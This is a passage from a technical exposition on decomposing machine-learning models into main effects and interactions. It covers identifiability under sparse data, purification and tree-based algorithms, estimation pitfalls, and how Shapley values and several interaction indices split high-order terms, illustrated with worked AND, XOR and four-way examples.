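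They choose the simplest of the possible solutions. Their algorithm starts with the constant, then goes through the main effects, the pairs, and so on, keeping a function only if it raises the rank. In the example it correctly drops φ12, but it can go wrong in larger tables. Suppose two inputs each have categories 0, 1 and 2, and only the cell (0,0) is empty, with the other eight equally likely. If the algorithm tries categories in numerical order, it keeps the interaction function built on (0,0), which averages −1, and reaches full rank before it tries a valid alternative. An analyst using this method on sparse data should therefore check that each interaction averages zero at every value of its inputs, and purify any that does not.

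The preference for low orders also assumes that main effects describe a function better than interactions whenever both fit the data. Ferrere and colleagues argue that low-order effects usually dominate, and that the omitted terms are not genuine interactions because the retained terms determine their values on the support. This is reasonable for summarizing predictions on existing cases. But in the XOR example, the preference would replace the interaction x1·x2 with three main effects, (x1 + x2 − x3)/2, even if the model's code multiplies x1 by x2. This lowers the order but increases the number of terms, so whether it is simpler depends on which measure one uses.

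The preference also doesn't settle ties between components of the same order. One of the researchers' tests uses the function sign(x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3) with x3 always equal to x2. The result has components for x1, x2 and their interaction but none for x3, although x3 appears in the formula. The algorithm processes x2 first, so swapping the two columns would put x3 in these components instead of x2.

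When the data cover only a small fraction of the possible input combinations, main effects alone can sometimes reproduce a model's predictions, but not always. In the mushroom data, 86 functions, each a constant or a main effect, reproduce the model's predicted probabilities almost perfectly. For a model that classifies poker hands, main effects explain only 0.3% of the variance, even though the 25,000 hands in the data are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

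### Outputs that no data test

The baseline and marginal decompositions avoid these ties because each has an explicit formula. But both rely on the model's outputs outside the support, so Hiabu and colleagues warn that models that agree on the data can get different explanations. Three functions show how much these explanations can differ when x1 and x2 are always equal and the baseline is (0,0).

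| Function | At (0,0) and (1,1) | At (0,1) and (1,0) | Main effects of x1 and x2 at 1 | Interaction at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 2·x1 + 2·x2 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 4·x1 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 0 |

Tests on real cases cannot distinguish these functions, although only the first has an interaction. Park and colleagues make their components unique by averaging over the product of the inputs' individual distributions in the data, but this average can also depend on input combinations absent from the data. If x1 and x2 are always equal, and are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, the product gives half its weight to (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur.

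This may be acceptable to an auditor, because the deployed model has a definite output at (0,1) and someone may submit such a case. But the interaction in the first row is the model's extrapolation, so a scientist can't treat it as a finding.

More data of the same kind will not determine how two inputs interact if the inputs never occur together. *Stable but Hidden* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) describes a dataset in which some materials contain element A and others contain element B, but none contain both. If x_A and x_B are the amounts of each element, any multiple of x_A·x_B is zero throughout the data, so adding it to a model changes no prediction there. In a baseline decomposition at zero, every component that contains both elements is also zero throughout the data, so adding or removing it changes no prediction there either.

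Agreement among models doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because they can all extrapolate in the same way. Sevi and Laulainen tested this on catalysts made from up to four of six elements. Three types of model largely agreed on which pairs of elements were hard to predict. But the amount of disagreement among the fitted models before any joint measurements was unrelated to their actual error (rank correlation −0.03).

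Joint measurements do help. For mixtures of six components and terms up to degree three, a missing pair leaves six coefficients unknown, so determining them takes at least six well-chosen measurements. In the catalyst data, Sevi and Laulainen used 15 measurements per pair to correct the model. Corrections built from the six terms with unknown coefficients had a median squared error 25% lower than corrections built from six generic terms. When the corrections used the right terms, two standard rules for choosing the measurements gave almost the same results.

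Strong assumptions can sometimes replace joint measurements. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) predict the effects of drug combinations from experiments with one drug at a time. They model the interaction as a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of doses plus random noise. Because the noise is added before the function is applied, single-drug results show the function's shape over a wider range than the doses alone would. Their proof also requires the interaction part to increase strictly with the noise, among other conditions.

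The researchers' method had a squared error of 1.05 on one set of drug combinations, compared with 1.68 for an additive neural network. On another set, the additive network had the lower error, 0.73 compared with 0.82. The researchers could not have known in advance from the single-drug data which set suited their assumptions.

### A diagnostic before fitting

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, ask when an interaction found by a neural network reflects the data. Their model forecasts a time series by adding up contributions from other series. It multiplies each contribution by gates, which are positive functions of further variables. For example, a gate might let temperature strengthen the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone.

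The gates are provably unique if the inputs fill a region of full dimension and the contributions are separable. Without such a region, uniqueness can fail. For example, if x2 always equals α·x1, the gates e^(a·x1) and e^(b·x2) multiply to e^((a + αb)·x1), so the data determine a + αb but not a or b separately.

Their diagnostic needs only the inputs. It takes the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix of the candidate inputs, including past values, and computes the effective rank

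(Σλ)² / Σλ².

This measure equals the number of dimensions if the inputs vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they all lie on a line. After fitting the model, the researchers retrain it from a different random start and check whether both runs select the same gating variable.

In simulations with 25,000 time steps, increasing the correlation between two gating variables lowered the effective rank from 3.00 to 1.54, out of a possible 4. At correlations of 0.99 and 1, none of the ten runs found both correct variables. With independent inputs, the model's success rate rose with sample size, from none of five runs at 1,000 time steps to four at 5,000 and all five at 25,000.

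| Real data | Effective rank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality, effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone | 4.04 to 4.12 | Temperature ranked first at all four sites |
| World Bank development indicators | 4.47 | Two runs selected different variables |
| Stock market volatility | 1.49 to 1.97 | Two runs agreed 44% of the time |

In the volatility result, the top-ranked interaction in each run led the alternatives by a factor of 1.9 to 5.8. A large margin within one run is therefore poor evidence that the interaction is identifiable.

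A second Beijing test is harder to interpret. The effective rank was about 3 or lower, and wind speed, the expected gating variable, never ranked first. But dew point ranked first at three of the four sites, so the expectation may have been wrong. No single cutoff for effective rank works in every case, because its maximum depends on the number of inputs and past values.

Kuskova and colleagues say that a high effective rank is necessary but not sufficient, and the XOR example shows why. Its three inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so they have the maximum effective rank of 3, even though the order of an effect is undetermined. The researchers' own example of undetermined order, x1·x2·x3 with x3 = x1, is easier to detect because the covariance matrix loses rank.

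### Checking a particular dataset

An analyst should first separate impossible combinations from possible ones that were not sampled. Recoding can remove the impossible ones, as it did for the one-hot colours. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) gives an example in which recoding reduces 16 combinations of species and sex to the six that can occur. But recoding to remove an unsampled combination would hide a gap that further measurements could fill.

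The next step is to divide continuous inputs into a few bins and count the cases in each cell for every pair of inputs. For each pair, the analyst can multiply the two inputs' individual frequencies in every empty cell and add up the products. The total is the share of the weight in a product-weighted average that falls on untested outputs. It is one half if two fair binary inputs are always equal, and one ninth in the example with three equally likely cells. Narrow bins leave more cells empty, while wide bins can hide gaps in the data, so it is worth trying more than one width.

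Two-way tables cannot detect the XOR problem, so the analyst also needs to check the rank of a matrix. This matrix has one row for each input combination that occurs in the data, and columns for the constant, the main effects and the pairwise products. For binary inputs coded 0 and 1, the matrices in the examples have the following ranks.

| Combinations that occur | Columns | Rank | What the data leave open |
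|---|---|---|---|
| All four for x1 and x2 | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| All except (1,1) | 4 | 3 | The coefficient of x1·x2 |
| Only (0,0) and (1,1) | 4 | 2 | The split between x1, x2 and x1·x2 |
| The four with x3 = x1 XOR x2 | 7 | 4 | Exchanges between main effects and interactions |

Removing one component's columns at a time shows which terms to flag. If the rank drops by the number of columns removed, the data determine that component's coefficients. Otherwise, the other columns can reproduce part of its contribution. The check needs the product columns, because the XOR example passes with main effects alone. Third-order interactions need their own columns.

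The check should use the same coding as the decomposition. If only the cell (1,1) is missing from the data, the main effects pass the check under 0/1 coding, because the baseline is (0,0) and they use only occupied cells. With a baseline at (1,1), every coefficient fails, including the constant, because each one depends on the missing cell. This is a good reason to choose a baseline that occurs in the data.

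Nearly empty cells do not reduce the rank, but they make the split fragile. The condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures this fragility. For two fair binary inputs, the condition number of their correlation matrix is the probability that they agree divided by the probability that they differ. It is 4 if they agree in 80% of cases and 99 if they agree in 99%. At 99% agreement, the split between the two main effects depends on the 1% of cases where the inputs differ, and the model may have learned little from so few examples.

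## Computing the components

Once an analyst has fixed the output, the inputs, the reference and the constraint, and the data cover enough input combinations, only one set of components meets all the conditions. Calculating it for a two-by-two table takes a few minutes by hand. For a trained model with many inputs, the calculation usually requires estimating averages or densities from a sample, and errors in those estimates can look exactly like effects.

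### Purification by hand

The purification algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues works on any model that is constant within each cell of a grid. Tree-based models have this form, because a tree cuts the inputs into intervals and returns one number per cell. Trees that use the same inputs add up to a single table. The algorithm therefore starts with one table for each set of inputs and a weight for each cell, such as the cell's share of the data. For a table with two inputs, the steps are:

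1. Compute the weighted mean of each row, subtract it from every entry in the row, and add it to the main effect of the row's input at that value.
2. Do the same for each column and the other input.
3. Repeat both steps until every row mean and column mean is zero.
4. Subtract the weighted mean of each main effect and add it to the constant.

With more inputs, the algorithm starts at the highest order and works down. A slice then runs along one input while the others stay fixed, and its mean moves to the table that lacks that input. Each step adds to one table exactly what it subtracts from another, so no prediction changes. (The published formula for the mean leaves out the division by the slice's total weight, although the convergence proof includes it. Anyone writing their own code should divide.)

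For AND, the whole function starts in the interaction table, with equal weights on the four cells. The row for x1 = 0 has mean 0 and the row for x1 = 1 has mean 0.5, so subtracting the row means changes the second row to −0.5 and 0.5. The column means are now −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting them leaves 0.25 in the two cells where the inputs are equal and −0.25 in the other two. The row means are still zero, so one pass is enough. Centring the main effects gives ±0.25 for each input and a constant of 0.25. The interaction has variance 1/16 and the output has variance 3/16, so the interaction's share is 1/3.

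Each cell where the inputs are equal now has weight 0.4, and each of the others has weight 0.1, as in the earlier lender example.

| Step | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Main effect of x1 (at 0, at 1) | Main effect of x2 (at 0, at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rows | 0, 0, −0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
| Columns | 0.16, −0.16, −0.64, 0.04 | 0, 0.8 | −0.16, 0.16 |
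| Rows | 0.064, −0.256, −0.544, 0.136 | 0.096, 0.704 | −0.16, 0.16 |
| Columns | 0.122, −0.314, −0.486, 0.078 | 0.096, 0.704 | −0.218, 0.218 |
| Limit | 0.1, −0.4, −0.4, 0.1 | 0.15, 0.65 | −0.25, 0.25 |

This time the column step changes the row means, so one pass is not enough. In the limit, centring moves 0.4 from the main effect of x1 to the constant and leaves main effects of ±0.25 for both inputs, as before. The interaction has variance 0.04, which is 1/6 of the total variance of 0.24.

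The main effects match those under equal weights only because both sets of weights are symmetric. If the inputs agree with probability a, and the two cells where they agree are equally likely, as are the two where they differ, the main effects are ±0.25 for every a. The interaction is (1 − a)/2 where the inputs agree and −a/2 where they differ, and its share of the variance is (1 − a)/(2 − a).

### How many passes it takes

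Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough when all the cells in a row have the same weight. One pass is also enough when the inputs are independent, because subtracting the column means then leaves the row means at zero.

For general weights, they state that the remaining error at least halves with each iteration. The error shrinks more slowly than that when the inputs are strongly correlated. In the table above, the correlation is 0.6, and the column corrections shrink from 0.16 to 0.058 from one pass to the next. That is a factor of 0.36, the square of the correlation. With weights of 0.475 and 0.025, the correlation is 0.9 and the factor is 0.81. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 7 passes in the first case and 33 in the second. For inputs with more categories, the long-run factor is at most the square of the largest correlation between any function of x1 and any function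 of x2.

In simulations on tables of up to 100 by 100, the first iteration moved almost all of the mass. But the random weights had no built-in correlation between the inputs, so this result is weak evidence about hard cases. A program should stop when the slice means are small enough rather than after a fixed number of passes.

The order in which the algorithm visits the slices does not affect the result. Purification is also linear, so for a model that averages many trained copies, purifying each copy and then averaging the tables gives the same result as averaging first and purifying once, provided the weights are the same. The open-source InterpretML package includes an implementation.

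### Tree ensembles without a full table

Purification gives the generalized functional ANOVA. For the marginal decomposition, the analyst can compute the averages directly, and the structure of a tree ensemble allows this to be done with much less computation. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu and colleagues give the example of a model made of two trees, one using inputs 1 and 2 and the other using inputs 3, 4 and 5. Treating the model as one function of five inputs requires 2⁵ − 1 = 31 marginal averages. But averaging is linear, so each tree can be decomposed separately and the matching components added together. This requires only (2² − 1) + (2³ − 1) = 10 averages, none involving the joint distribution of more than three inputs.

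The R package glex computes the components exactly for xgboost, a widely used library for boosted trees, and for random planted forests. The computational saving disappears if the trees are deep, because the number of averages doubles with each additional input a tree uses.

TreeHFD, which Bénard introduced in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025), estimates the generalized decomposition of a tree ensemble from a data sample. Unlike purification, it does not require the analyst to supply a density. According to Ferrere and colleagues, it is practical only for shallow trees and assumes that no leaf is empty, which rules out sparse data. The Python package treehfd implements the algorithm and can restrict the calculation to main effects.

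### Methods that only query the model

Some methods need no access to the model's internals. The most general applies the alternating sum from earlier to a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this yields a valid decomposition whenever v(S) depends only on the inputs in S and equals f when all inputs are known. Their package, nshap, estimates components and interaction indices this way. With ten inputs, one case requires 1,024 values of v, or about 100,000 model calls if each value is an average over 100 background rows.

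For categorical inputs, solving the linear system Γc = μ of Ferrere and colleagues gives the generalized decomposition without iteration. For AND with weights 0.4 and 0.1, the solution is c = (0.4, −0.125, −0.125, 0.04). The interaction is 0.04 times its building block, which is 2.5 where the inputs agree and −10 where they differ, so its values are again 0.1 and −0.4.

Exact computation is feasible up to roughly 10,000 cells. Computing the full decomposition and the Shapley values took half a second on a dataset with 1,728 cells and 54 seconds on one with 12,960, about a hundred times as long for 7.5 times as many cells. Larger grids require the greedy selection described earlier, stopped early. On 784-pixel black-and-white images of digits, computing 674 main-effect functions took 10 seconds and reproduced 54% of the variance of a neural network's output. Computing 10,000 functions took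 15 minutes and reproduced 86%.

For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues turn their explicit basis into a least-squares estimator. The method standardizes each input and maps it to the range from −1 to 1, then estimates the densities of single inputs and pairs with low-degree polynomials. These densities determine the basis functions, and regressing the model's predictions on them gives the coefficients. With eight inputs, pairwise interactions and polynomials up to degree 10, there are 1 + 80 + 2,800 = 2,881 candidate basis functions, and an automatic selection step keeps a subset.

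Computing the components took about 11 seconds on a laptop for an xgboost model of California house prices, using a dataset of 20,640 rows. The components reproduced 86% of the variance of the model's predictions. The other 14% may include real higher-order interactions, but some of it may be approximation error, because smooth polynomials fit the jumps in a tree model poorly and the selection step may have dropped useful terms. The researchers have not yet proved how fast the estimates approach the true components as the sample grows.

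Iwasawa and Matsumori's Maximum Interpretation Decomposition approximates the model with low-order terms instead of decomposing it completely. It minimizes the squared difference from the model's predictions, subject to the same zero-slice-mean condition as purification. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) describes an R package that does this for main effects and pairs, using a grid for continuous inputs. If several solutions fit equally well, the package selects the one with the smallest sum of squared effects. When two inputs are always equal, it therefore divides their effect evenly, whereas the greedy method for categorical inputs gives all of it to whichever input comes first.

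With 10,000 rows and 16 inputs, midr has to estimate 3,400 numbers. This took about 50 seconds with the solver used when the solution is assumed to be unique, and 18 seconds with the fastest solver. The fastest solver cannot detect whether the solution is unique, so it is a poor choice for data with gaps.

### Building the constraint into training

An analyst who has not trained a model yet can choose one whose components satisfy the constraint from the start. pureGAM, by Sun and colleagues, does this exactly for categorical inputs through the way it codes them. For a pair of binary inputs, the code is 1 at (0,0), and at each other cell it is the probability of (0,0) divided by that cell's probability, with a minus sign where the inputs differ. If each cell has weight 0.4 where the inputs match and 0.1 where they differ, the code is 1 where they match and −4 where they differ. Every row and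 column then has a weighted mean of zero, so any multiple of the code is a valid interaction. The purified interaction of AND is 0.1 times this code.

For numerical inputs, pureGAM estimates densities with a kernel smoother and adds a penalty when slice means differ from zero, so the constraint holds only approximately. This did not seem to reduce accuracy. pureGAM predicted better than the Explainable Boosting Machine on 18 of 23 real datasets, and better than GAMI-Net, a neural-network GA2M, on 17.

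*Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* builds a related constraint into each tree of a Bayesian ensemble. A tree for two inputs splits each input once, giving four leaves. During fitting, the algorithm draws one leaf value at random, and the constraint determines the other three. The method produces many plausible ensembles, and the variation among them shows how uncertain each component is.

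However, the constraint in these trees uses each input's own distribution and ignores the correlation between inputs. In the lender example, each input equals 1 for half of the applicants, so a tree's four leaf values are proportional to 1, −1, −1 and 1. If the Bayesian trees and pureGAM both learned AND perfectly from the same applicants, the interaction values would be ±0.25 for the trees, and 0.1 and −0.4 for pureGAM. An analyst comparing their plots might think the models had learned different functions.

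| Method | What it computes | What it needs | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | Generalized functional ANOVA | Tables of effects and cell weights | More passes under strong correlation |
| glex | Marginal decomposition | The trees and a data sample | Doubles with each extra input in a tree |
| TreeHFD | Generalized functional ANOVA | The trees and a data sample | Shallow trees, no empty leaves |
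| Alternating sum (nshap) | Decomposition for a chosen value function | Model queries and background rows | 2^d averages per case |
| Categorical linear system | Generalized functional ANOVA | Predictions and cell probabilities | About 10,000 cells if exact |
| Continuous least squares | Generalized functional ANOVA, cut off at pairs | Predictions on a sample | Depends on estimated densities |
| midr | Best approximation with main effects and pairs | Predictions on a sample | Leaves out higher orders |
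| pureGAM | Pure components of its own model | Training data | A new model; approximate for numerical inputs |
| Bayesian trees | Functional ANOVA that treats inputs as independent | Training data | A new model; repeated random sampling |

For an existing tree model with low-order interactions, purification or glex seems the best starting point, since both are exact for the weights or data sample the analyst supplies. pureGAM and the Bayesian trees can explain an existing model only if the analyst trains them on its predictions, and the fit may then be imperfect.

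### Estimation errors that look like effects

Even an exact algorithm depends on its weights, and weights estimated from a small sample can be badly wrong. Suppose a lender estimates the weights for AND from 20 applicants. If 8 have both a job and a clean record, 8 have neither, 2 have only a job and 2 have only a clean record, the estimated weights are exactly right, and each main effect has a step of 0.5. If instead 3 have only a job and 1 has only a clean record, the step is 0.29 for a job and 0.71 for a clean record. The lender would conclude that a clean record matters more than twice as much as a job, although AND is symmetric in the two inputs.

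If four of the 20 applicants fall in the two rare cells, a three-to-one split between the cells is more likely (50%) than an even one (38%). The rare cells have a large influence because the interaction in each cell is inversely proportional to that cell's probability.

Lengerich and colleagues also consider Laplace weights, which add a uniform table to the observed one. Adding one imaginary applicant to each cell of the three-to-one sample gives counts of 9, 9, 4 and 2, and steps of 0.37 and 0.63. This reduces the error in that sample but introduces one in the perfectly representative sample, where the counts become 9, 9, 3 and 3 and the interaction's share rises from 1/6 to 1/5.

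For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues argue that a density estimate only has to capture the overall trend, because its purpose is to enforce the constraint. That standard seems too loose for regions with little data. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, their method raises any estimated density below 0.01 to 0.01. Where the true density is 0.002, the building block is a fifth of its proper size, and its slice means are no longer zero.

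Sampling error also affects the alternating sum. Bordt and von Luxburg demonstrate this with a checkerboard function, where estimates from too few samples contain lower-order terms that the function does not have. In a simple version, each of d independent inputs is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and f is their product. Fixing only some of the inputs and averaging over the others gives zero, so f consists entirely of the interaction of all d inputs, and any lower-order terms in an estimate come from sampling error.

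However, an average over n background rows is not exactly zero, and its typical error is 1/√n. A component of order k combines 2^k such averages with uncorrelated errors, so for k below d its typical error is √(2^k/n). With 100 rows, this is 0.14 for a main effect, 0.2 for a pairwise interaction and 0.8 for a six-way interaction, in a function whose values are ±1. Reducing the six-way error to 0.1 takes 6,400 rows. An analyst could easily mistake the resulting nonzero terms for a complicated pattern of weak effects. They are real only if the analyst means the 100 rows themselves to be the reference distribution.

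Leaving out higher-order terms can create false effects even with unlimited data. Let x1 and x2 be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let f = x1·x2. Let x3 equal x1·x2 in 80% of cases and −x1·x2 in the rest. All eight combinations of values occur, and the generalized decomposition correctly gives x3 no effect. But the best approximation with main effects alone is 0.6·x3, because x3 is correlated with the omitted interaction x1·x2.

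Sun and colleagues note that fitting main effects first and then fitting pairwise interactions to the residual can miss the best solution. In this example, the second stage adds 0.64·x1·x2, and the combined model still leaves 23% of the variance unexplained. Fitting main effects and interactions together recovers f exactly. A large main effect in a first-order summary may therefore be due to an interaction between two other inputs.

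Purification can also make existing noise visible. Lengerich and colleagues found that main-effect curves sometimes became rougher after purification. The noise was already in the model's interaction tables, and the algorithm moved it into the curves along with the row and column means. Smoothing a curve afterwards may make it easier to read, but the components then no longer add up to the original model unless the analyst reports the difference.

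### Checking the result

The components should add up to f. After purification, a discrepancy larger than rounding error indicates a mistake in the code. This check is much weaker for the alternating sum, because the sampling errors cancel in the total. In the checkerboard example, the components add up to exactly ±1 at every point even with a single background row.

For an approximation such as midr's, the analyst should measure the unexplained share of the variance on cases not used in the fit. Asashiba and colleagues approximated a neural network trained on simulated data with ten inputs, using 2,000 rows to fit the components and another 2,000 to test the fit. The unexplained share was 0.12% on the fitting rows and 0.53% on the test rows. Both are small, but the fourfold gap shows that the approximation had partly adapted to the fitting rows.

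Next, the components should satisfy the constraint. For the generalized decomposition, this means computing the weighted mean of every slice of every interaction. A common shortcut is to check only that each interaction is uncorrelated with its own main effects. An example by Sun and colleagues shows that this is not enough. Let x1 and x2 be uniform over the triangle where both are positive and their sum is at most 1, and let f = x1·x2. One decomposition that passes the shortcut has

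f1 = 0, f2 = (x2 − 1/3)/10, f12 = x1·x2 − f2 − 1/12.

Swapping the roles of x1 and x2 gives another decomposition that also passes. But the slice mean of f12 is −0.1 at x1 = 0 and +0.05 at x1 = ½, which is large for a function that ranges only from 0 to 0.25, so both decompositions fail the slice check.

Ferrere and colleagues use a version of the shortcut for their continuous estimator. They report the largest cosine between an interaction and the main effects of its inputs, which is a correlation once the components have mean zero. Their values reach 0.096. Some departure from zero is normal in a finite sample. When they evaluated exactly known components on 100,000 rows, the cosines averaged about 0.0025. On their bike-sharing data, with 17,379 rows, a value of 0.095 is well above what sampling alone would usually produce. Several of their models have a reported value of zero because the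 decomposition contains no interactions.

The check must also match the constraint, because a correct marginal decomposition can fail the slice test. For AND with weights 0.4 and 0.1, the marginal interaction is 0.4 where the inputs agree and −0.1 where they differ, so its weighted slice means are 0.3 rather than zero. The marginal constraint instead requires the components that contain x1 to sum to zero at every value of x2 when averaged over x1's own distribution. The main effect of x1 averages −0.15 and the interaction averages +0.15 at both values of x2, so the decomposition is correct.

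Running software on a function with known components is a useful check before applying it to a real model. The running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with normal inputs and a correlation of 0.3, is suitable because the marginal, conditional and generalized decompositions all give different curves. The test therefore also shows which decomposition the software computes. Adding an input that the function does not depend on shows how large a false effect the estimator produces at a given sample size.

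Finally, the analyst should resample the data with replacement, re-estimate the weights or averages, and recompute the components while keeping f fixed. For the 20 applicants with the three-to-one split, about 36% of such samples omit the one applicant with only a clean record. An additive function fits the remaining three cells exactly, so the interaction is zero in those samples. The original interaction table therefore depends on that one applicant.

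Retraining the model on each sample changes f too, so the spread in the estimated curves includes differences between models as well as estimation error. Asashiba and colleagues did this 50 times with small neural networks and two highly correlated inputs. The partial dependence curves differed widely between runs, while the curves from midr and from accumulated local effects stayed close to the true function. The networks agreed where there were data and differed elsewhere, so the spread in the partial dependence curves came from differences between the models. An analyst who sees such a spread can check how much the estimator contributes by repeating the calculation with one fixed model.

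## Summarizing high-order terms with Shapley values and interaction indices

A model with ten inputs has 1,024 components, so even an exact decomposition is too long to read. Most explanation software reports one number per input, or one per input and one per pair. If it deleted the higher-order components, the remaining numbers would no longer add up to the prediction. Analysts therefore usually distribute each high-order component among the low-order ones, using one of several rules. They choose this rule in addition to the constraint and the reference. Two analysts who agree on every component but use different rules can report pairwise interactions with opposite signs.

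Shapley values and interaction indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs, and the earnings are its prediction for one case.

### Value functions and dividends

The rules start from the value function v(S), the model's output for a case x when only the inputs in S are known. When no inputs are known, the output v(∅) is the constant. The baseline, marginal and conditional methods each define a value function. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal one, the expected outcome if someone intervened to set the inputs in S.

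The dividend of S is the part of v(S) that no strict subset of S accounts for:

m(S) = v(S) − Σ m(T), summed over the strict subsets T of S.

For the running example f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 at the case (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), v is 0 when neither input is known, 1 when only one is known and 4 when both are known. The dividends are therefore 0 for the empty set, 1 for each input and 2 for the pair. These equal the components of the baseline decomposition at (1, 1). Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so a dividend is a component evaluated at one case.

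Bordt and von Luxburg show that a value function yields a decomposition, and they also prove that every decomposition comes from a value function. Given any decomposition, let v(S) be the sum of all components whose inputs lie in S. The dividends of this v are the original components. Decompositions and the value functions that meet their earlier conditions therefore correspond one to one.

The match need not be sensible. The middle row of the first AND table, where the interaction was negative, corresponds to a value function that returns x1 when only x1 is known, x2 when only x2 is known, and 0 when neither is known. This amounts to assuming that an unknown input equals 1 if the other input is known and 0 if it isn't.

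A value function can depend on how the software stores the model. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) describe path-dependent SHAP as the most widely used variant for tree models, but warn that it can explain equivalent trees differently. When a tree tests an unknown input, this method follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

In the lender example with correlated inputs, consider an applicant who has both a job and a clean record, and a tree that computes AND by testing the job first. If only the job is known, the tree weights the record test by the 80% of employed applicants who have a clean record, so v is 0.8. If only the record is known, it weights the job test by the 50% of all applicants who have a job, so v is 0.5. Subtracting the constant of 0.4 gives dividends of 0.4 for the job and 0.1 for the record. A tree that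 tests the record first makes the same decisions but swaps these two dividends.

### One share per input

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the inputs involved:

φ_i = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

Equivalently, the Shapley value of input i is the average change in v when i is revealed, if the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), each input in the running example gets its own dividend of 1 plus half of the interaction, for a total of 2.

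Shapley values are the only rule for assigning shares to single inputs that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to f(x) − v(∅) (efficiency). Two inputs that play the same role in v get equal shares (symmetry), and an input that never changes v gets a share of zero (dummy). If a model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models (linearity).

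Because Shapley values summarize a function with one number per input, quite different functions can have the same values. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the dividends for x1, x2 and their interaction are 0, 0 and 1 for AND, 1, 1 and −1 for OR, and ½, ½ and 0 for the average (x1 + x2)/2. Each input has a Shapley value of ½ in all three functions.

The same thing happens when we divide variance. Fumagalli and colleagues show that if the inputs are independent and v(S) is the variance of the average output given the inputs in S, the dividends are the variances of the components. In the earlier variance table for the running function, the interaction's share ranges from 4% to 100% depending on the distribution, but each input's Shapley share is 50% in every row.

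### Five rules for reporting pairs

Reporting pairs separately keeps more of this information, but the same four properties no longer determine a unique answer. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) call the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index an open research question. Each proposed index adds a requirement or drops one.

Most of the rules use the mixed difference of a pair i, j when the inputs in some other set T are already known:

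v(T and i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T).

The Shapley interaction index for players i and j is the average of their mixed difference over random orderings of all players, where the pair counts as a single player and T is the set of players that come before it. The index satisfies a recursive relation, in which it equals the Shapley value of i when j is always known minus the Shapley value of i when j is never known. It does not satisfy efficiency, so the reported numbers need not add up to the prediction.

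Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values again add up to the total. For sets of n inputs, the largest size reported, they equal the Shapley interaction index, and the values for smaller sets are adjusted to make the sum correct. When n = 2, each input's own value is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the pair values that involve it.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) introduced the Shapley-Taylor index in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. It leaves each dividend of order below n unchanged and divides each dividend of order above n equally among the n-input subsets of its inputs.

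Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses weighted least squares to choose values for single inputs and pairs, so that the values within each set S of known inputs add up as closely as possible to v(S). The sum must equal v(S) exactly when no inputs or all inputs are known.

The Banzhaf interaction index averages the mixed difference over all subsets of the other inputs, weighting each subset equally. It preserves the rule that two inputs treated as one get the sum of their separate values. Like the Shapley interaction index, it does not satisfy efficiency.

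These rules can give very different results for a single four-way interaction. Let f = x1·x2·x3·x4, with the case (1, 1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0). Then v is 1 when all four inputs are known and 0 otherwise, so the only nonzero dividend is the four-way dividend of 1. An analyst who reports terms only up to order 2 must distribute this 1 among four single-input values and six pairwise values.

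- Shapley interaction index: the mixed difference of a pair is 1 if both other inputs are known and 0 otherwise. The pair comes last in one third of the orderings of three players, so its value is 1/3. Each single value is the Shapley value, 1/4.
- n-Shapley: the pairs are again 1/3. Each input belongs to three pairs, so its own value is 1/4 − ½·3·(1/3) = −1/4.
- Shapley-Taylor: the six pairs share the dividend equally and get 1/6 each. The single values are the inputs' own dividends, which are 0.
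- Faith-Shap: by symmetry, every single value is some number a and every pair value some number b. The method's weights, added up over sets of the same size, are in the ratio 1 : ¾ : 1 for sizes one, two and three. It therefore minimizes a² + ¾·(2a + b)² + (3a + 3b)², subject to 4a + 6b = 1. The solution is a = −0.20 and b = 0.30.
- Banzhaf interaction index: both other inputs are known in one of four subsets, so each pair gets 1/4. All three other inputs are known in one of eight, so each single value is 1/8.

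| Rule | Each single value | Each pair value | Total of 4 singles and 6 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| n-Shapley | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |

The three rules with a total of 1 also agree if the analyst splits each pair value equally between its two inputs. Every input then ends up with its Shapley value, 1/4. Equal splitting gives the Shapley values for any model, because the resulting values have all four Shapley properties.

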